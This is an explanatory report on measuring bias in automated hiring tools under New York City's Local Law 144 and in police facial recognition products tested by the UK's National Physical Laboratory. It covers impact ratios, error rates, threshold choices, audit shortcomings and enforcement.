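An accuracy test needs cases with known answers, which are rare in hiring. An employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how well the people it rejected would have done. Testers of hiring tools therefore mostly compare how many applicants of each sex and race a tool advances. New York City began requiring this comparison in July 2023 under Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

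### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. Under the city's 2023 rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's score and a manager's opinion equal weight.

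An employer within the law has three duties:

- It may use the tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year.
- It must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown.
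- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one.

These duties fall on the employer, though the vendor often holds the data. In the city's example, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor provides the auditor with records from several of its customers.

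### Selection rates and impact ratios

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

- Selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.40
- Impact ratio for women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The impact ratio for men is 1.00 because they have the highest selection rate, against which the other groups' rates are measured. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio for women is exactly 0.8, and it would be 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

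The ratio of selection rates doesn't account for how many people applied. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.80, but a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, if 500 men and 400 women advance, the ratio is still 0.80 but chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The ratio also behaves differently in generous and strict selections:

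| Men advanced, of 100 | Women advanced, of 100 | Impact ratio for women | Women rejected for each man rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 80 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

In the second row, the tool rejects women four times as often as men but still satisfies the four-fifths rule. In the third row, it breaks the rule by a wide margin because of two applicants.

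Auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, because a gap in a combined group may not show up in the first two sets. In the city's worked example of a résumé screener, women have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. That ratio is based on only 17 applicants, 7 of whom the tool advanced, and advancing one more would have raised it to 0.90.

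The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish this exception because it can exclude the groups most exposed to bias from the ratios. American Indians and Native Hawaiians each make up well under 2% of New Yorkers. A fixed percentage is also a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure. In a sample of 168 applicants, the size of another of the city's examples, an auditor must report the ratio for a group of four, but in a pool of 100,000 the auditor may leave it out for a group of 1,900.

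### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools score each applicant and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, objected to a draft of this rule. They work at Holistic AI, which sells bias audits. They point out that comparing the share of each group that scores above the median amounts to assuming that the employer advances half of its applicants. An employer with 200 applicants and five interview slots sets a much higher cut-off, where the gap between groups may be quite different.

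In one of their theoretical examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, but scores vary much more in group B than in group A. If the scores follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 6 points in group A and 14 in group B, the results are as follows.

| Cut-off score | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 (group B) |
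| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 (group A) |

An audit under the rules would include only the middle row, so an employer with a cut-off of 60 could publish a perfect ratio while advancing group B at five times the rate of group A.

Filippi and colleagues also had real data from a recruitment company on 77,460 candidates whose sex and ethnicity were known. The company had trained ten scoring models and advanced candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. Checking each model for both characteristics gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median test and the company's real cut-off gave different results on whether some group fell below 0.8.

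In three of the four cases, the median test missed a low ratio. In one of these, the two ratios were close, at 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the real cut-off. The other two concerned candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratios were 0.85 and 0.88 at the median but 0.75 and 0.78 at the real cut-off. In the fourth case, the median test raised a false alarm about Asian candidates. This is modest evidence from one company, but its cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers had not expected the two tests to differ much.

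They propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average would also have failed to flag both groups of mixed ethnicity, at 0.83 and 0.84, but the second measure would have flagged them. They concede that neither is needed when the employer's cut-off is known, since the auditor can calculate the ratio there. That is better for a buyer, which has to choose a cut-off before using the tool anyway.

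### A result without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the impact ratio, so a tool can't pass or fail a "bias audit" under it. To illustrate a proper audit, the city's rules use a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". They list, without comment, impact ratios of 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with such results could post them and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

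The city required only disclosure. According to Wright and colleagues, the hope was that job seekers would make informed choices, which would give employers a reason to use fairer tools. Early news coverage suggested a stricter requirement, with NBC News reporting in 2023 that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

Other laws do forbid discrimination, which gives employers a reason not to publish a low ratio. Publishing it satisfies one regulator but may give evidence to another, or to a rejected applicant's lawyer. The federal risk may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the law on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects on a group.

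### What 116 published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the results. Two of its six authors work at the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group. The team looked for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job, in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register and employers posted their reports in different places. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

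In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

This is compatible with an earlier count by Wright and colleagues, who collected 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios and found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. A complete audit has 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.96^23, or about 61%. Some low ratios will also be chance results in very small groups, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased. The 96% doesn't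 show that the tools are unbiased either, since a single low ratio for a large group can affect thousands of applicants.

#### Where the data came from

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, which the rules call historical data. Another 16% used "test data", meaning any other data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. The rules allow test data only where there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and the employer must explain how the auditor obtained the test data.

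In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out near 1.00 and any tool would look fair, however it would have scored real people. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Real records have their own difficulty, because an auditor may pool them from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Here is an invented example with two employers that use the same tool and set different cut-offs:

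| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

An employer that advances women at half the rate of men may publish a ratio of 0.90 if the audit pools its data with other employers' data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all appear to have posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools sold by HireVue.

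#### Gaps and errors in the reports

In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. They couldn't find the type of job in 62%. An impact ratio was above 1 in 54% of the audits, which is impossible under the city's definition. These audits compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. The researchers had 25 reports from 2023 but found a 2024 successor for only 13, even though an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year.

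Some companies drew broad conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the size of each group and the number of applicants with missing data. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards, in some cases even though the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a failure.

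### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. The calculations leave these people out, and if there are many of them the true impact ratio may be far from the published one. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far. Take a group with *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool advanced, and suppose that *x* further applicants have no recorded race or sex. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

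*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

To calculate the lower limit of a group's selection rate, the researchers assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to that group and that the tool rejected them all. For the upper limit, they keep the first assumption but assume that the tool advanced them all. They then divide both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed, to get a range for the impact ratio.

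Add 20 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example, in which the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

- Lower limit for women: 40 / 120 = 0.33, an impact ratio of 0.33 / 0.50 = 0.67
- Upper limit for women: 60 / 120 = 0.50, an impact ratio of 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00

When the published ratio is 0.80, the true ratio could therefore be anywhere from a clear breach of the four-fifths rule to perfect equality. With 200 unknown applicants, it could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.60, and a reader could learn almost nothing from the published ratio. Several of the audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones.

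Among the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. It places all the unknown applicants in the group being examined, an extreme case that the researchers say is unlikely in practice. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide between the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be women, narrowing the range to between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

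The researchers also doubt the milder assumption, because earlier research on how employers collect such data suggests it rarely holds. The 70% and 28% figures measure how much the audits leave unresolved, not how many tools are biased. Auditors could easily narrow the range, since the employer or vendor should know which of the unknown applicants the tool advanced, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the selection rate for those applicants.

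### Employers that published nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Wright and colleagues had earlier searched employer by employer. About five months after the law took effect, they had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

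These low numbers don't show that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The law can apply to one employer and not to another with the same tool, because it depends on how much weight each gives to the score. An employer may also not know about the law or still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, put its report where the students didn't find it, or be withholding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

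This freedom also affects the ratios that employers do publish. An employer can see its results before deciding whether to publish them, and if they look bad, it can give the tool less weight so that the law no longer applies. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. A public test that let legal research vendors withdraw after seeing their scores was distorted in the same way.

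The fines give employers little reason to decide differently. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year at most, and note that a discrimination case can cost an employer much more.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The commissioner also said that the number of complaints had not been significant and that the department would continue to put education first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

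Six months later the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's note to clients, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had called the city's public hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of these test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

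The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These findings are one office's reading of the documents, and no tribunal has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample and gains business when employers expect stricter enforcement.

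The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

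Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's review found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. When an employer has published nothing, whether the department has this power matters more than any of the accepted recommendations, because job seekers who don't know that a tool exists are unlikely to complain about it.

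Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that by November he had a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is less certain that hiring tools will receive much of the department's attention. The rules it has proposed in this period concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions under Local Law 144 had been rare up to June 2025, and there is little public sign that they have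 become common since.

### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would have ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample. A tool that chose the best-qualified men and picked the same share of women at random would also have ratios close to 1.00, although it would treat qualified women badly.

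A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool has misjudged anyone, either. If a larger share of the men than of the women who apply for a driving job hold the required licence, a tool that checks licences without error will advance a larger share of the men. According to Burrows, the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer needs other evidence to answer that, such as a comparison of the scores of people it hired with their later performance, or a test that changes only the name on an application.

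The ratio also describes only one step in hiring. One tool may screen the applications, a second may score a video interview, and a manager may then choose from those who remain. If women have an impact ratio of 0.90 at each of these three steps, every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run audits at the company Eticas.ai, report that human decisions made after the tool's output can significantly change the final result. They also warn that auditors depend on data supplied by the company under audit, and propose that regulators fully check a small random sample of audited systems.

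Even so, the impact ratio has one large practical advantage, which Galdon Clavell and González Sendino acknowledge as the reason the city chose it. The employer needs only the number of applicants in each group and the number who advanced. Error rates require a record of who would have done the job well. If they are calculated from the performance of the people hired, they leave out the people the tool wrongly rejected, whom a bias audit most needs to find.

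The calculation can also use real applicants and the employer's real settings, so it picks up differences from the job advertisement, configuration or cut-off as well as from the model. An employer that finds a low ratio in a large group has good reason to ask for an explanation before relying on the tool, even though it doesn't know the cause.

A buyer can compare selection rates before the tool affects anyone by running it on last year's applications, with the intended cut-off, and counting who would have advanced. If the buyer recorded applicants' sex and race, it can then calculate impact ratios for its own jobs and applicants, which a vendor's pooled audit can't provide.

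## Facial recognition and the comparison of error rates between groups

Testers of facial recognition can compare error rates between groups instead of selection rates, because they can photograph volunteers, record who they are and so know the right answer in every case. An employer, by contrast, never learns how its rejected applicants would have done. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, used this method in its 2025 and 2026 reports on three products for British police. Police were already using one of them, the government had bought the second to replace it, and the third scans passers-by in the street.

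### How a face search works

An officer submits a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. The software compares the face with every picture in a reference database, scores each one for similarity, and returns a candidate list of the most similar pictures. The user can limit the list's length and set a threshold score that candidates must exceed to appear. A person then decides whether any candidate is a real match.

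A retrospective search takes place after an incident and uses a probe image from CCTV, a phone or social media. UK police forces compare the image with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when a score passes the threshold.

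A tester runs some searches for people whose picture is in the database and others for people whose picture is not. Each kind gives one rate:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone at all above the threshold.

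The second rate is measured per search rather than per comparison. A search of 180,000 pictures gives the software 180,000 chances to find a lookalike. While the rate is small, it rises roughly in proportion to the size of the database, so ten times as many pictures produce about ten times as many false positives. If the user sets no threshold, every search for someone who is not in the database returns a false candidate, because the software always lists the closest matches.

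### 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody photographs

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that searches the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) describes the test design, which NPL largely reused for the other two products.

The Metropolitan Police had photographed the 401 volunteers in 2022. They were aged 12 to 76, came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. Each posed for custody-style photographs and for a phone and a digital camera, indoors and outdoors, and nearly all took selfies.

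The police supplied about 180,000 real custody photographs for the reference database, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. The balance matters because the software mostly confuses people with others of their own group. If the database held more pictures of one group, people in that group would have more chances of a false match, and the test could not separate that effect from a fault in the algorithm.

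NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style picture in the database and 3,914 with it left out, or about ten of each kind per person. Searches for the same person aren't independent, because someone who resembles a stranger in the database may trigger the same false match repeatedly. The margins of error appear to allow for this, since the standard error on one false positive rate for Black women, 9.9%, is 2.6 percentage points, about twice what it would be if the searches were independent.

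NPL called a difference between groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. It did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about one in 20 comparisons between groups with the same underlying error rate would look significant. The main differences between ethnic groups in the Cognitec test are too large for this to explain, because chance alone would produce differences that large less than 0.1% of the time.

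### Cognitec's results at different thresholds

With no threshold, Cognitec's software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when NPL applied thresholds.

| Group | True matches found at 0.9 | False positives at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 | False positives at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 91.9% | 0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
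| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false positives, but it missed 13% of the true matches for Black volunteers and 2% of those for Asian volunteers. At 0.8, it found at least 98% of true matches in every ethnic group, but nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned someone else. At the same threshold, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

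The 60 Black women accounted for roughly 590 searches, with no errors at a threshold of 0.9. By the 3/*n* rule, their true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 5% if each woman counts as a single trial.

Press reports said that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two rates, which is nearly ten percentage points. The standard error for White women is as large as the rate itself, as happens when only one person in a group has a false match. One more or one fewer volunteer with a false match would have changed the ratio greatly. At a setting of 0.7, the ratio is below 5 but the difference is 57 points, so judging by the ratio alone would make a much worse setting look fairer.

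### Why the setting decides the verdict

Suppose a tester records the highest score any stranger's picture received in each search. Those scores are generally higher for Black women than for White men. A threshold of 0.9 is above all of them, so it removes every false positive and, with them, the difference between groups. A threshold of 0.8 is above nearly all the scores for White volunteers, but some of the scores for Black women exceed it and produce false positives.

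Raising the threshold also removes genuine matches, and removes more of them in groups whose genuine matches score lower, such as Black men. NPL reported no threshold at which the false positive and true positive rates were both equal across groups. At 0.9 only the false positive rates were equal, while at 0.8 the true positive rates were nearly equal but the false positive rates differed. Definitions of fairness often conflict like this, so a tester has to decide which error matters more and to whom.

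In a retrospective search, a false positive falls on somebody in the database, who may become a suspect. A missed match mostly leaves the police without a lead. NPL's criteria allow for such differences in consequence. It considers a product equitable at a given setting if any of these is true:

- the groups do not differ;
- they differ, but not by a statistically significant amount;
- the difference is inconsequential for the people it affects in real use.

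On false positives, Cognitec's software meets the first criterion at 0.9. At 0.8 it fails the first two, and the police would have to show that the extra false matches do no harm.

The second criterion makes a small test easier to pass than a large one, because a real difference is less likely to be statistically significant with few volunteers. In Cen and Alur's terms, the product is presumed fair, and anyone who doubts it must produce the evidence. A buyer should therefore look at the size of the difference and its margin of error, as well as whether the product passed.

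NPL also estimated who would wrongly come top of the candidate lists if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, 9% of these false candidates would be Black women, who accounted for about 1% of the arrests, and 29% would be White men, who accounted for 69%. If police instead searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would make up 37%. NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect the lists more than bias in the algorithm does. These figures support that conclusion, but even when the searches match the arrests, the algorithm makes Black women's share of false candidates about nine times their share of arrests.

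### The stricter threshold that police reversed

Police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year before the Home Office published NPL's results. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, cites internal police documents. In September 2024, chiefs learned of an NPL review that had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The following month, the council restored the old threshold after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

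According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of true matches. The drop in police searches was far larger, though neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would disclose the threshold in use. Many of the lost results may have been false matches, or genuine matches may score lower when the probe image is a poor CCTV still. The published figures don't separate the two explanations, but the police could have done so by sampling the lost results and checking how those cases ended.

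The Police National Database is about 100 times as large as NPL's test database, so false matches are more likely than in NPL's tests. At a threshold of 0.85, NPL found a false positive rate of 0.2%, which would rise to about 20% if it grew in proportion to the database's size. This is a rough estimate, because the real database isn't balanced between groups and the proportional rule becomes less exact at higher rates.

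The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the decision to revert was made "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and pointed to reissued training and guidance. Losing an investigative lead can leave a dangerous person free, and no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

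The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO was still discussing the matter with the Home Office the following March, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which also called for every force to test routinely for bias. In the APCC statement, two of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces wrote that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

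The Home Office replied that the bias appeared "in a limited set of circumstances". Outsiders can't judge how limited those circumstances are while the threshold remains secret. The Home Office also said that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. Its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

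### Cognitec's reply and NIST's tests

Cognitec responded that the police were using old software. It had released version 5.5 in 2020 and was selling version 5.9 by the time of the report. A company manager told the trade outlet Biometric Update that several upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

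Tests by the US standards institute NIST give this some support. Since late 2019, NIST has assessed how successive algorithms submitted by vendors perform across demographic groups. It reports a false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between two different people that the algorithm wrongly accepts, whereas NPL's false positive rate covers a whole search. Cognitec's algorithms did worst on West African women aged 65 or over, for whom the false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024. Cognitec says the 2024 algorithm is more accurate than the one in version 5.5 and less accurate than the one in 5.9. The improvement is therefore plausible, but NIST's figures do not cover version 5.9 itself.

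The leading algorithms in NIST's tests now make few errors overall, but large differences between groups remain. Policing Insight reports that the top 16 miss fewer than 1% of true matches when testers hold false positives at 0.3%. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, cites a US science policy group's finding about the best-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The article doesn't name the test, but the groups suggest that the figure comes from NIST's data. How much this ratio matters depends on the underlying rates. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher would be about one in 28,000, which is small for one comparison but not for a search of millions of pictures.

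A buyer who relies on NIST's results also needs to check that the product contains the algorithm the vendor submitted.

### Idemia, tested before deployment

The Home Office chose the replacement, from the vendor Idemia, in an open competition that scored bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in Home Office tests. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) then tested the algorithm before police began using it. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every genuine match scored 3,981 or more and no stranger scored above 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who were not, so error rates could not differ between groups.

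Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's, so the table below compares settings at which their overall false positive rates are similar.

| False positives | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 | Idemia at 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

Idemia's rate for Black women is about three times that for White women at both settings. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at either setting, but a test with 60 Black women could miss a real one. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, true-match rates differed significantly between groups. The algorithm found 90.2% of true matches for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

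The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". NPL's results support that claim for thresholds in the gap between strangers' scores and genuine matches' scores, but not for every threshold. A test with no errors also can't show how close the product is to making some. Blurred probe images would probably lower the genuine scores, and a database of many millions would give strangers more chances of a high one, so the gap could narrow or close. NPL warns that police may have to adjust the threshold for image quality. Police would need to repeat the test with the images they actually submit before relying on a setting such as 3,500.

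### Corsight's Apollo 4 and its publicity

For live facial recognition, the volunteers walked past cameras during five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, usually ten times each. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later ran the saved video through Apollo 4, an algorithm from the vendor Corsight. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) used a watchlist of 180,000 pictures so that there would be enough false alerts to study. NPL used those results to estimate the rates for smaller watchlists, closer in size to those police use.

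| Threshold | True matches found | False alerts in the test | People who triggered them | Expected false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 passers-by |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

When NPL found a significant difference between groups, it compared the false alert rates with guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. The difference was significant at a threshold of 50. With a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, so the product was not equitable by this test. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate was about 1 in 3,700, and the same software passed at the same threshold.

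At a setting of 55, which some forces have used, NPL considered the product equitable for both watchlists because the differences were not significant. But there were only seven false alerts, all for Black or Asian volunteers. The group rates imply that five came from one Black woman, whom the software mistook for someone else on about half of her walks. NPL states that the number of false alerts is too low to reveal a difference between groups. The result is therefore only weak evidence that false alerts affect all groups equally, though it is good evidence that they are rare at this setting.

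Corsight AI (2026) claimed more than NPL's findings support in a press release on 23 March. It said the findings showed consistent error rates "regardless of who is being observed", but the test produced too few false alerts to show this. It did not mention that NPL had found the product not equitable at 50 with the larger watchlist. It also claimed "the highest identification performance", although NPL's report covers only one product. The company described a range of lighting conditions, but NPL recorded that every filming day was bright and sunny.

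The release also contains an error that hurts Corsight's own case. It says a false positive rate of 0.17% significantly exceeds police guidelines, but that rate, which is for the watchlist of 180,000, is about 1 in 570 and worse than the suggested 1 in 1,000. For a watchlist of 18,000, the rate is 0.017%, which easily meets the guideline. A buyer could find both problems by reading NPL's summary. Broad claims of equal treatment can also bring legal trouble, as the FTC's case against the face recognition vendor IntelliVision showed.

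### A second test on the street

Essex Police uses Corsight's software and commissioned the University of Cambridge to test it in working conditions. 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The figure in NPL's test was 89%. False matches were extremely rare in both tests.

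Several differences could explain the gap. NPL ran the algorithm on saved video and compared it with good photographs taken the same day, whereas Cambridge tested the whole application with the force's own cameras and settings. Conditions also affected NPL's results. The share of true matches found at 55 varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, slightly more than between ethnic and sex groups.

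A difference that is not statistically significant in one study may still be real. NPL found that Apollo 4 recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, but could not rule out chance as the reason for the gap. Cambridge also found that the software recognised Black men best, and its result was statistically significant, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). Black men on a watchlist are therefore more likely to be stopped than White men on the same watchlist, even if the software makes no false matches.

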